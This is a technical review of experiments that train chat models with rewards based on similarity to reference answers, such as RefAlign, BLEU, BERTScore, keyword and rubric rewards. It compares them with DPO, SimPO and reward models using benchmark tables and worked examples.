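Wang and colleagues compared a similarity reward with SFT but not with preference training. Zhao and colleagues tried to make both comparisons for RefAlign, their method that replaces the reward model with BERTScore. They trained two policies on reference answers and compared the results with scores that another group had published for DPO and eight related methods. The comparison with SFT is fairly sound, but the one with preference training is much weaker because the other group's models learned from a different source of supervision.

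### One update

RefAlign's training loop is short:

1. The policy writes K answers to a prompt.
2. BERTScore compares each answer with the reference answer. The reward is the recall score multiplied by a factor that depends on the answer's length.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward to get the advantages.
4. It cuts any advantage above 0.1 or below −0.1 back to that limit.
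5. A policy-gradient step uses these advantages to update the policy.

In the experiment on general preferences K was 2, the smallest number that allows a comparison. Suppose the policy answers the basil prompt twice and earns rewards of 0.70 and 0.62. The average is 0.66, so the advantages are +0.04 and −0.04, and neither reaches the limit. The policy's parameters then move in the direction

½[0.04 ∇log π(y₁|x) − 0.04 ∇log π(y₂|x)] = 0.02[∇log π(y₁|x) − ∇log π(y₂|x)].

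With two answers, the update raises one and lowers the other by the same amount, so it is much like a DPO update on a preference pair labeled by BERTScore. The main difference is the weight. DPO gives every pair the same weight at the start of training, whereas RefAlign's weight is a quarter of the gap between the rewards, up to a gap of 0.2, where the limit applies. If the rewards had been 0.70 and 0.68, the weight would have been 0.005 instead of 0.02.

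RefAlign leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which is sensible for a noisy metric. With two answers, that division would give a near-tie as much weight as a clear win. However, every token shares its answer's advantage, so if the better reply contains one bad sentence, the update reinforces that sentence too.

Besides the policy, RefAlign needs only the network that supplies BERTScore's vectors. It has no reward model, value model (critic) or reference model. In this experiment, the network was a 407-million-parameter version of BART. BERTScore's only lead over a reward model in the researchers' earlier ranking test also came with BART.

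Without a reference model, the objective doesn't penalize drift from the starting policy, so in the three-answer basil example the best policy would never give answer A. Training was probably too short to reach that policy. Zhao and colleagues made one pass over about 60,000 prompts at a low learning rate, in batches of 512, which is only about 120 updates. Longer training could move the policy further from its starting point.

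### Why the length factor hardly matters

BERTScore recall rarely falls when an answer gets longer, so Zhao and colleagues added a factor that favors short answers. The full reward is

R(x, y) = [1 + 1/(C + |y|)] · recall(y, y*),

where |y| is the answer's length in tokens and C is a constant, which they set to 40. The factor is about 1.007 for an answer of 100 tokens and about 1.002 for one of 400.

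If two answers both have a recall of 0.70, one with 100 tokens scores 0.7050 and one with 400 tokens scores 0.7016, so the extra 300 tokens lower the score by 0.0034. A rise in recall from 0.7000 to 0.7034 would offset this. Recall is the average of the best match scores for each word in the reference answer, so with a 400-word reference, those scores would need to rise by about 1.4 in total. If the extra text improved the best matches of five words by 0.3 each, the longer answer would score higher.

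Changing C would not help much. With C at zero, the same 300 tokens would lower the reward by about 0.005. The policy's two attempts at a prompt may also be much closer in length than 100 and 400 tokens. For answers of 380 and 420 tokens, the factor changes the reward by about 0.0001, compared with the gap of 0.08 in the worked example.

Zhao and colleagues also truncated very long reference answers. They acknowledge that the two measures together had only a marginal effect on the length of the trained models' answers.

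### The experiment and its baselines

The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that many preference-training experiments use. The policies were Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both of which could already follow instructions. UltraFeedback has no high-quality human-written answers, so Llama-3.3-70B wrote three answers to each prompt. A model prompted to compare replies then chose the best of the three as the reference answer.

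The scores for preference training came from a different paper. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, introduced a variant of DPO that also needs no reference model. Its loss is

L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻|x) − γ ).

SimPO scores an answer by the average log probability of its tokens, so a long answer does not get a larger update just because it has more tokens. Training pushes the two answers' scores apart until the preferred one leads by a set margin, γ.

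Meng and colleagues had each policy generate five answers to every UltraFeedback prompt. PairRM, a model trained to compare answers, scored all five, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair. The researchers then trained each policy on its pairs using DPO, SimPO and the other methods. These baselines therefore use preference labels made by a model, not by people.

### Results on Mistral-7B

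The table gives the main results on Mistral-7B. The lengths are average characters per answer on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 14.7% | 1,518 | 12.6% |
| SFT on the reference answers | 21.0% | 20.9% | 2,010 | 15.8% |
| DPO | 26.8% | 24.9% | 1,723 | 16.3% |
| SimPO | 32.1% | 34.8% | 2,091 | 21.0% |
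| RefAlign | 31.5% | 34.9% | 2,379 | 18.3% |
| SimPO on pairs labeled by BERTScore | 35.9% | 40.7% | 2,492 | 24.1% |

The most informative comparison is between RefAlign and SFT, because both started from the same policy and learned from the same reference answers. RefAlign raised the original model's length-controlled win rate by 14.4 points and SFT raised it by 3.9. The 10.5-point gap is too large to be sampling noise, and RefAlign's advantage agrees with most of the RLSR results. Zhao and colleagues also point out that Zephyr's developers tried imitating preferred answers at this stage and did no better than with DPO.

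RefAlign and SimPO performed about equally well on AlpacaEval 2. The 0.6-point difference between them is too small to be meaningful, since Meng and colleagues give standard deviations of about 1.3 or 1.4 points for their Mistral scores. RefAlign's 4.7-point lead over DPO is about two and a half times the uncertainty in the difference.

RefAlign compares less favorably on Arena-Hard. It scores 18.3%, between the 95% confidence intervals for DPO (15.2% to 18.0%) and SimPO (18.8% to 22.7%). If RefAlign's own interval is about as wide, it could be as good as SimPO or no better than DPO. Arena-Hard's prompts are mostly technical problems. Similarity to a reference answer may be a poorer guide there, as BLEU was on mathematics, but a single score can't establish that.

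Judging by answer length, RefAlign seems to have done more than copy the teacher's long answers. SFT on those answers raised the average length to 2,010 characters, which is probably close to the length of the references. RefAlign's answers averaged 2,379 characters, 18% longer than SFT's, which is consistent with a reward based on recall.

### Results on Llama-3-8B

On Llama-3-8B, RefAlign had the highest raw win rate of the three trained models below, but its answers were longer, and its length-controlled win rate was the lowest.

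| Training | Length-controlled | Raw | Raw minus length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 25.3% | −0.7 |
| DPO | 40.3% | 37.9% | −2.4 |
| SimPO | 44.7% | 40.5% | −4.2 |
| RefAlign | 38.9% | 47.0% | +8.1 |

RefAlign's raw rate is 6.5 points higher than SimPO's, but its length-controlled rate is 5.8 points lower, a gap about three times the uncertainty in the difference. Its length-controlled rate is level with DPO's. RefAlign's answers were longer than SimPO's, so the judge's bias toward long answers probably explains much of the raw lead. Even so, RefAlign raised the original model's length-controlled rate by 12.9 points, which extra length is unlikely to explain.

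A good MT-Bench score would add little to this evidence, because almost any two methods will look comparable on that test. Meng and colleagues used it to test the original Llama model and nine preference-training methods, and with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, all ten scores fell between 6.7 and 7.0. The same models' length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 26.0% to 44.7%. The researchers attribute the narrow range on MT-Bench to its small number of questions and its practice of scoring each answer alone.

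### Using similarity to label pairs

The last row of the Mistral table shows a hybrid of RefAlign and SimPO. It sampled three answers to each prompt from the policy during training, used their BERTScore similarity to the reference to choose a preferred and a rejected answer, and trained the policy on that pair with SimPO's loss. The hybrid had the best score on every metric in the table, and its answers were the longest.

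The hybrid scored 4.4 points higher than RefAlign on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 5.8 points higher on Arena-Hard. Both used the same reference answers and metric, so the gains came from how the algorithm used the scores, or from settings such as sampling three answers instead of two. One possible reason is that a label keeps only the order of the rewards. If BERTScore is reliable for which answer is better but not for how much better, discarding the size of the gap does little harm.

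An earlier study of summarization, which Zhao and colleagues cite, is consistent with this. Yang and colleagues used METEOR to label preference pairs and trained a reward model on them. METEOR failed when they used it directly as the reward for reinforcement learning.

The hybrid also beat the original SimPO by 3.8 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 3.1 on Arena-Hard, but this doesn't show that BERTScore labels pairs better than PairRM. Meng and colleagues built all their pairs before training began, while the hybrid labeled fresh answers as the policy changed. A similar change helped in the summarization experiments by Swamy and colleagues, even with the same preference data. The hybrid also used a lower learning rate and a larger margin than SimPO did for this policy.

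Despite SimPO's length adjustment, the hybrid's answers averaged 2,492 characters, against 2,091 for SimPO with PairRM's labels. The adjustment does not affect which answer BERTScore scores higher, so if that is usually the longer one, the policy still learns to write long answers.

### What differed besides the reward

Copying baseline scores is common, and here it has some merits. Both groups started from the same instruction-tuned models, took prompts from the same dataset and used the same two public test sets. Meng and colleagues also tuned the baselines carefully, trying four learning rates for each method as well as method-specific settings, so Zhao and colleagues did not compare RefAlign with weak baselines.

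The scores still depend on choices unrelated to the reward. In later runs with Llama-3-8B, Meng and colleagues changed only SimPO's learning rate, and the length-controlled win rate was 38.8% at the lowest rate and 53.7% at the highest. That difference is larger than any gap between RefAlign and the copied Llama scores. They also used different sampling temperatures to generate the AlpacaEval answers, 0.5 for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama. A group that runs every method itself can hold such settings fixed or tune them all equally, which is hard to do with published scores.

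The difference in supervision is the more serious problem. RefAlign's policies learned from answers by a 70-billion-parameter model, while DPO and SimPO used the policy's own answers, ranked by PairRM. RefAlign's score therefore reflects both the method and a strong teacher. SFT on the same teacher answers was not enough to reach that score, but this result doesn't show how well DPO would have done with the same teacher.

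Better supervision can substantially improve the results of preference training. Meng and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment, replacing PairRM with ArmoRM, a stronger reward model. DPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 40.3% to 48.2% and SimPO's from 44.7% to 53.7%, though they also changed SimPO's settings. Both methods reached a raw win rate of 47.5%, slightly above RefAlign's 47.0%, and DPO's length-controlled rate was more than nine points above RefAlign's. These results date from July 2024, before RefAlign.

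A better test would use Llama-3.3-70B to label pairs of the policy's own answers, then train the policy on those pairs with DPO. Both conditions would then have the same teacher, so the comparison would test whether the teacher is more useful for writing reference answers or for labeling preferences.

### Comparisons that remained

RefAlign trains without preference pairs, but preparing its data required comparing answers. Choosing the best of three answers takes at least two comparisons if a model compares them in pairs, or about 120,000 for 60,000 prompts. The selecting model compared answers much as PairRM does, but output only the best one. It is unclear how much of RefAlign's performance depends on this selection.

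Zhao and colleagues argue that collecting reference answers from people would take no longer than labeling pairs. An annotator can find the best of K answers in K − 1 comparisons, while labeling every pair takes K(K − 1)/2. For five answers, that is 4 comparisons instead of 10. But with two answers, both tasks take one comparison, which already produces a preference pair. The calculation also leaves out the time spent writing the answers, which is slower work than comparing them.

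### What "comparable" can mean

Zhao and colleagues describe RefAlign as comparable to established preference-training methods. Their results support a limited version of this claim for general helpfulness. With selected answers from a strong teacher, training on BERTScore can bring a policy of 7 or 8 billion parameters to about the level that DPO reaches with PairRM's labels, and sometimes higher. A developer who has such answers but no good reward model could reasonably use RefAlign instead of SFT.

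Neither group collected human preference labels for these experiments, so the results do not show that reference answers are as good as those labels. They also do not show that similarity matches the best model-generated labels, since ArmoRM's labels gave much better results. Shi and colleagues later reported higher scores from reference answers after replacing the metric with a reference-guided judge, reaching 73.1% on AlpacaEval and 58.7% on Arena-Hard with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

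Models with equal chat scores can also differ in how much training weakened their other abilities. The SimPO run that reached 53.7% on AlpacaEval lowered Llama-3-8B's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 78.5% to 57.4%. A run with half the learning rate kept that score at 77.0% but reached only 44.6% on AlpacaEval. RefAlign's AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores can't show whether it causes a similar drop.

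Zhao and colleagues call reference answers written by people the gold standard in theory, but leave training on them to future work. Such references could work better or worse than the ones Llama-3.3-70B wrote. The model probably wrote in a fairly uniform style, which a policy can learn from thousands of similarity scores, whereas Meta found that its human writers varied a great deal. But people might write shorter references. A moderately long answer could then match nearly everything in the reference, and the policy would have less to gain from writing more.

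## Experiments that change only the reward: similarity scores and judges against reward models

Two groups trained all their models themselves and changed only the reward, whereas Zhao and colleagues relied on published scores for preference training. Chang and colleagues found that BLEU came close to a reward model. Shi and colleagues found that ROUGE and BERTScore fell well short of a reward model, while a judge that read the reference answer matched the reward model. Neither group collected new human preferences for training. Their reward models were trained on existing preference data, so the experiments compare reference answers with reward models that any developer can download.

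### BLEU and a reward model on the same prompts

Chang and colleagues ran GRPO with three different rewards. For each prompt, the policy generated eight answers of at most 512 tokens. They scored the answers by BLEU against the reference answer in one run, with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model in another, and with random numbers in a third. All three runs used the same 5,000 prompts, the same learning rate and 1,250 updates. The researchers also ran SFT on the reference answers to the same prompts.

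The policies were base models, without their developers' alignment training. Llama-3.1-8B was too weak at chat to use as it was, so it first had one pass of SFT on the full pool of 50,000 prompts. Each score below is the average of four tests on a scale of 0 to 100: MT-Bench, two versions of Arena-Hard, and WildBench. GPT-4.1-mini judged all four.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
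|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | Not run |
| SFT, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, 1,250 updates | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| The developer's own chat model | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

Training Qwen2.5-7B with BLEU as the reward added 10.3 points, and training it with the reward model added 11.6. The difference comes entirely from MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions. On the other three tests, the two trained models were within 0.6 points of each other. On the 3B model, BLEU produced about three fifths of the gain that the reward model did. No method improved Llama much, and the best, one pass of SFT, left it 6.9 points below Meta's own chat model. Random rewards did almost nothing for the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse, so GRPO alone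 does not explain the gains.

The comparison with imitation depends on how long SFT runs. One pass over 5,000 prompts takes 1,250 GRPO updates, because each update covers four prompts with eight answers each. SFT covers 32 prompts per update, so the same pass takes about 156. When Chang and colleagues ran SFT for 1,250 updates, it beat BLEU by 1.2 points on the 7B model and 3.9 on the 3B model, and the two were level on Llama. They point out that no comparison between such different procedures is strictly fair. Still, SFT does not sample answers, so 1,250 updates of it should also take less compute than 1,250 of GRPO. On these averages, a developer with good reference answers would have had little reason to use BLEU instead of longer SFT.

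The scores on WildBench's creative tasks don't suggest that training with BLEU causes any special weakness in creative writing, at least as judged by GPT-4.1-mini, despite the worry that BLEU might penalize originality. The 7B model scored 66.7 with BLEU, 67.2 with the reward model and 60.4 after one pass of SFT. BLEU scored 3.1 points lower than the reward model on the 3B model and 3.1 points higher on Llama.

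### Prompts and references that suit BLEU

In smaller runs with 1,000 prompts, training worked best on hard prompts, those where the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. Qwen2.5-7B reached 45.3 when trained on the hardest prompts, 40.7 on random ones, 38.8 on those of medium difficulty and 33.4 on the easiest, slightly below its score before training.

A low BLEU score often meant that the base model had not answered the question. When asked for headlines about renewable energy, for example, it wrote a programming exercise with some Korean text in it. BLEU easily separates an answer like that from a relevant one. On easy prompts, all eight answers may already resemble the reference, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation then magnifies small and mostly meaningless differences in score.

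This selection could have put the reward model at a disadvantage. To check, the researchers retrained the policies on the 5,000 prompts where the reward model gave the untrained policy its lowest scores. The averages for the three policies were 45.8, 35.4 and 27.8, no better than before and clearly worse for Llama. However, they did not train with the reward model on random prompts, where BLEU lost almost five points.

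They also varied the references and the metric, again on Qwen2.5-7B and the 1,000 hardest prompts.

| Reward | Average |
|---|---|
| BLEU, the dataset's own references | 45.3 |
| BLEU, five references | 44.2 |
| BERTScore, five references | 44.2 |
| Reward model | 44.1 |
| BLEU and reward model combined | 43.9 |
| BLEU, references by o4-mini | 42.9 |
| BLEU, references by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
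| BLEU, references by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
| BLEU and ROUGE-L combined, five references | 41.6 |
| BLEU, references by DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| BLEU, references by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

Here BLEU beats the reward model by 1.2 points, but with 5,000 prompts it lost by 1.3. A gap of this size can evidently reverse when the training set changes, so the 7B results are best read as a tie. Combining BLEU with the reward model had improved agreement with human choices, but it did not improve training.

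The dataset's own references, nearly half of them written by people, worked better than those from any single teacher model. A small Llama model was almost as useful a teacher as Claude. Gemini's references were nearly useless, and their length may explain why. They averaged about 670 tokens, but the policy had to stop at 512, so it could never match a typical reference in full. The brevity penalty would also favor responses that used all 512 tokens. The researchers had filtered out any of the dataset's own references that were longer than 512 tokens.

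### Are the answers more factual?

Chang and colleagues also tested whether the 7B models' statements were true. They used VeriScore, a system that splits an answer into separate claims and looks for support for each one in web search results. If an answer makes n claims and S of them have support, its score is

P = S/n, R = min(S/K, 1), F1@K = 2PR/(P + R),

where K is the median number of claims per answer for that set of questions. An answer with five claims, three of them supported, has a precision P of 0.6. If K is 4, its recall R is 0.75 and its score is 0.67. Recall stops answers from scoring well by saying very little.

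| Questions | Measure | SFT | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA (200) | F1@K | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
| | Precision | 57.2 | 56.0 | 63.9 |
| LongFact (100) | F1@K | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| | Precision | 82.6 | 81.6 | 84.9 |
| AskHistorians (100) | F1@K | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |
| | Precision | 48.4 | 45.0 | 49.4 |

The BLEU-trained model had the highest precision on all three sets, three to eight points above the model trained with the reward model. This is the study's best evidence that BLEU adds something a reward model lacks. BLEU gives credit for matching the reference's names and figures, while a reward model has to judge a claim using what it learned in training. SFT scored low on FreshQA because its answers were short, averaging 87 tokens, and made too few claims to score well on recall.

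A response can contain supported claims without answering the question correctly, as the researchers acknowledge. One question asked for the age of the world's oldest verified living person. All three models named Kane Tanaka, each with a different birth date, and VeriScore marked none of the dates as supported. The BLEU-trained model also listed wars and inventions from her lifetime, which added several supported claims that were irrelevant to the question. VeriScore also marked the claim that she was the oldest living person as supported, but not the claim that she was still alive.

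### What two annotators preferred

Language models judged all the chat benchmarks, so Chang and colleagues added a small human evaluation. Two co-authors compared answers from the two GRPO-trained 7B models on 120 prompts, 30 from each test, without knowing which model had written which. The researchers first removed opening words that could have identified the models. The BLEU-trained model began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", and the other began 35% with "Sure!"

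One annotator rated the BLEU model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases and the other in 52.5%. These figures count ties as successes, which raises the score of whichever model is named first. If an annotator declared 50 ties and gave each model 35 wins, each would be "at least as good" in 85 of 120 cases, or 71%, although neither was better.

The published numbers show roughly how much the ties matter. The two percentages mean that BLEU won or tied in 144 of 240 judgments, so the reward model won the other 96 outright. Both annotators picked a winner on only 63 prompts, so each of the other 57 produced at least one tie. BLEU therefore won at most 87 judgments outright. If ties also counted in the reward model's favor, it would have been at least as good in 64% or more of the judgments, compared with 60% for BLEU.

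A difference this small could easily be chance, and the result is compatible with the two models being equally good or with either one having a moderate lead. On the 63 prompts where both annotators picked a winner, Cohen's kappa for their agreement was 0.34, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If both annotators chose each model about equally often, they agreed on roughly two thirds of those prompts.

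### Five ways to label the same policy's answers

Shi and colleagues ran SFT on DeepSeek-V3's answers to 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The resulting policy wrote five new answers to each prompt, and a scorer picked the best and worst to form a pair for DPO. The runs differed only in the scorer, which was ROUGE, BERTScore, the reward model ArmoRM, the policy judging without a reference, or the policy judging with DeepSeek-V3's answer as a reference. The researchers tried several values of β for each scorer and reported the best result.

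They did this with two policies, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had been through SFT only. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval and scores on Arena-Hard, here with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| SFT on the reference answers | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
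| Then DPO, ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Then DPO, BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Then DPO, policy judging alone | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then DPO, policy judging with the reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Then DPO, ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Using the similarity metrics as rewards improved on SFT by 8 to 11 points on Arena-Hard, but ArmoRM led BERTScore on AlpacaEval by 15.1 points with Llama and 11.5 with Qwen. The judge given the reference answer matched ArmoRM on Llama and was slightly ahead on Qwen, so the reference answers contained enough information to match this reward model, but ROUGE and BERTScore did not capture it.

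Most of the judge's improvement did not depend on the reference, though. On AlpacaEval with Llama, the judge alone raised the score by 13.6 points over SFT, and showing it the reference added another 5.6. Across the four columns, the judge without a reference achieved 70% to 87% of the full gain over SFT. The reference added 2.3 to 5.6 points, a useful improvement given that the developer already had the answers from the SFT stage.

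SFT on the frontier model's answers gave Llama its largest single gain, 28.9 points on AlpacaEval. When the researchers skipped SFT and applied DPO with ArmoRM's labels to the original Llama model, the score rose only to 49.2, less than SFT alone achieved. On Qwen, DPO without SFT scored lower than SFT on AlpacaEval (32.6 against 48.8) but higher on Arena-Hard (58.6 against 56.5). Imitating a frontier model can thus beat preference training that doesn't use its answers. ArmoRM's best results in the table also depend on the reference answers, because those runs started from the SFT policy.

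Shi and colleagues describe the method as self-improvement without outside human or AI feedback. This is less true of the Llama runs, because Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through preference training when it became the judge. Its ability to choose between answers may come partly from comparisons that Meta had paid for. The Qwen judge had been through SFT only, and the method did slightly better against ArmoRM with that judge, so preference training of the judge does not seem necessary. But other preference-trained models wrote many of the answers the Qwen judge had learned from.

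### A weaker teacher, and different kinds of task

DeepSeek-V3 scores 84.8 on AlpacaEval, far above either policy. Shi and colleagues repeated the Llama runs with answers from GPT-4o-mini to test the effect of a less capable teacher.

| Training | AlpacaEval, DeepSeek-V3 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o-mini | Arena-Hard, DeepSeek-V3 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the reference answers | 53.9 | 28.7 | 42.2 | 40.7 |
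| Policy judging alone | 67.5 | 42.6 | 53.8 | 41.7 |
| Policy judging with the reference | 73.1 | 44.4 | 58.7 | 58.3 |

The judge still did better with the reference than without it, which Shi and colleagues take as a sign that the method doesn't need a frontier teacher. The results differed greatly between the two tests. On Arena-Hard, the weaker teacher barely lowered the final score, and the reference added 16.6 points. On AlpacaEval, the reference added only 1.8 points, and the final score fell by 28.7 points to 44.4. That was below the 49.2 achieved by training the original Llama model on ArmoRM's labels, without any reference answers. With an ordinary teacher, plain preference training was therefore the better choice on AlpacaEval but much the worse one on Arena-Hard. The researchers did not repeat the ROUGE, BERTScore or ArmoRM runs with this teacher.

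They also used GPT-4o to sort the test prompts into four kinds of task, and compared judging with and without DeepSeek-V3's answers as references. References helped both policies substantially on coding and mathematics, where the judge can check a result against a correct one. On creative tasks, they still helped Llama considerably but helped Qwen less. Shi and colleagues suggest that Qwen may not have had enough post-training to use references well on open-ended tasks. If so, the judge's earlier preference training matters most for prompts where references are hardest to use. But the comparison covers only two policies, from different families, so other explanations are just as possible.

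### When people rate the results

Li and colleagues, who built PrefBERT, ran a third experiment that changes only the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on about 30,000 prompts, using ROUGE-L, BERTScore, PrefBERT or a 3-billion-parameter reward model as the reward. GPT-4 rated answers to the test prompts from 1 to 5. Unlike Shi and colleagues, they also had people rate their models: four of the researchers rated answers to 150 of the test prompts without seeing the models' names.

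| Training | GPT-4's rating | People's rating | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| SFT on the reference answers | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| Reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |

GPT-4 ranked the GRPO run trained with the reward model first, but people ranked it below every other GRPO run and the starting model, mainly because its answers were so long. Judged by GPT-4 alone, this reward model would have seemed far better than similarity. AlpacaEval's length correction gives Shi and colleagues some protection against the same mistake, but a human evaluation of their models would be more convincing.

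The similarity metrics also did poorly as rewards. People rated the resulting models about the same as the starting model, and GPT-4 rated them lower. The references, which included Reddit posts, were probably no better than what the policy could already write. SFT on these references did far more damage than training with the similarity rewards. Those rewards barely rose during training, so the policy may have avoided the same harm only because it learned so little from them.

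### Why similarity kept up in one study and not in the other

Chang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues disagree partly because they used different tests. Only Shi and colleagues used AlpacaEval, where the gap was widest. But their results also differ on Arena-Hard, which both used. BLEU trailed the reward model by 0.5 points on Qwen2.5-7B in Chang and colleagues' study, while ROUGE and BERTScore trailed by 4.8 and 7.7 points on a model from the same family in Shi and colleagues' study.

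The choice of prompts is the explanation with the most direct support. Shi and colleagues used all 60,000 prompts, whereas Chang and colleagues kept only the tenth of their pool where training on BLEU had the most to correct. With random prompts, the average score from BLEU training fell by 4.6 points. Nobody tested the reward model on random prompts, but if its results had held steady there, most of the difference between the studies on Arena-Hard would disappear.

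The policies' starting points probably mattered too. A base model that lapses into Korean can improve a lot by becoming more similar to almost any sensible answer. Shi and colleagues' policies had already been trained on the reference answers for two epochs before the similarity scores were used, and their five answers to a prompt were probably all competent. Choosing between competent answers requires measuring quality, which a count of shared words mostly doesn't do. The Llama runs by Chang and colleagues are a partial counterexample, because that policy had also been through SFT and BLEU still worked about as well as the reward model. However, the reward model gained only 2.5 points there, so BLEU had little room to do worse.

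The algorithm is a less likely explanation. DPO on the best and worst of five answers uses only the extremes, where even a crude metric should be fairly reliable, and Zhao and colleagues got better results from BERTScore by turning it into pairs. But pairs may suit a judge even better. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of reward model on the same preference labels, one that outputs a score and one that compares answers in words. A Llama policy trained with GRPO reached 30.1% on AlpacaEval with the scoring model. With the comparing model, it reached 32.3% when the reward was the model's confidence and 34.6% when the reward was the number of rival answers each answer beat. Their judges saw no reference answers, but the result suggests that Shi and colleagues' judge benefited from making ten comparisons per prompt, and that it might do worse if it had to give GRPO a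 score for each answer.

A stronger reward model would also widen the gap, but similarity trailed badly behind ArmoRM in Shi and colleagues' study and nearly matched a Skywork model in Chang and colleagues' study, and ArmoRM looks like the weaker of the two. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, ran GRPO on the same policy and prompts with different reward models. Without written reasoning, the policy's average on three chat tests rose from 7.1 to 8.8 with ArmoRM, to 32.1 with the Skywork model that Chang and colleagues used, and to 33.1 with a newer Skywork model. ArmoRM may still be adequate for ranking five answers once, as DPO requires, but fail when GRPO optimizes against it for many steps.

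The same experiments suggest that Chang and colleagues may have got less out of their reward model than they could have. Bhaskar and colleagues used that model to raise the WildBench score of a Llama-3.1-8B policy, already trained with SFT, by about 22 points on a 100-point scale. Chang and colleagues gained 2.9 with the same reward model, algorithm and base model. Bhaskar and colleagues used prompts from real conversations, allowed answers of up to 4,096 tokens and averaged each update over 512 answers instead of 32. They also used different SFT data and a different scoring setup, so the two gains are only roughly comparable. But Chang and colleagues' limit of 512 tokens left the reward model little room to improve long answers, which may be part of the reason BLEU did about as well. Jiang and colleagues later compared BLEU with the newer Skywork model on a different set of prompts.

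## Experiments that reward keywords, checklists or the probability of the reference answer

BLEU gives as much credit for matching "in the" as for matching "top inch", although only the second phrase is useful to a basil owner. Several groups have therefore tried other rewards than overall similarity to the reference answer. They reward the policy for including the reference's key terms, for meeting a checklist based on it, or for reasoning that makes the reference more probable.

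### Keywords in order

Jiang and colleagues split RLVRR's reward into content and style. For the content reward, GPT-4o-mini reads the prompt and lists the points a good answer should cover. For each point, it then picks keywords of one or two words from the reference answer. The keywords make up about 15% of the reference on average, so the policy can phrase the rest in its own way.

During training, a program searches the policy's answer for the keywords and lists them in order of appearance, including repeats. It does the same for the reference. The score depends on the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of keywords that occurs in both lists in the same order, with gaps allowed. If there are M key points, and point m has the keyword list K*ₘ in the reference and Kₘ in the policy's answer, then

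R_content = (1/M) Σₘ |LCS(K*ₘ, Kₘ)| / max(|K*ₘ|, |Kₘ|).

Suppose the reference answer is "The usual cause is overwatering, which rots the roots. Check the soil, and water again only when the top inch is dry." Its two key points are the cause, with the keywords "overwatering" and "roots", and the remedy, with the keywords "soil", "top inch" and "dry". The policy writes, "This looks like overwatering. Wait until the top inch of soil is dry."

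For the cause, the answer has one of the two keywords and scores 1/2. For the remedy, it has all three keywords but in the wrong order: "top inch", "soil", "dry". The longest series in the right order has two keywords, so the score is 2/3. The content reward is the average of the two scores, 0.58.

This answer loses marks for a harmless change of word order, but the formula also discourages padding. An answer that listed the three remedy keywords twice would have a list of six keywords and an LCS of three, so it would score 1/2 instead of 1. To allow for different wordings, Jiang and colleagues use three reference answers per prompt and keep the best score for each key point.

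For the style half, GPT-4o-mini writes three to six small programs that check an answer for features of the reference, such as length and formatting, with weights that add up to one. In the example, they might check for 15 to 30 words (weight 0.5), no headings (0.3) and a single paragraph (0.2). The policy's answer has 13 words, so it fails the first check and its style score is 0.5. The full reward is the average of the two halves, 0.54.

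These programs check what an answer mentions without checking whether its claims are correct. The incorrect reply "Overwatering never harms the roots. Keep the soil moist and never let the top inch get dry." earns the maximum reward of 1 because it has every keyword in the right order and passes all three style checks.

### Checklists based on the reference answer

A judge with a checklist could catch that mistake. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model read each prompt and its reference answer and write a list of criteria, called a rubric. The lists averaged 7.5 items. Each item has a label that sets its weight: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. If cⱼ is 1 when the judge finds that an answer meets item j and 0 otherwise, the reward is

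R = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ.

A rubric for the basil prompt might have two essential items (check whether the soil is damp, and let the top inch dry out), one important item (explain that overwatering can rot the roots) and one pitfall (avoid advising more water). The weights add up to 3.6, so a reply that gives both instructions without the explanation scores 2.9/3.6, or 0.81. The reply about keeping the soil moist scores 0 if the judge reads it correctly.

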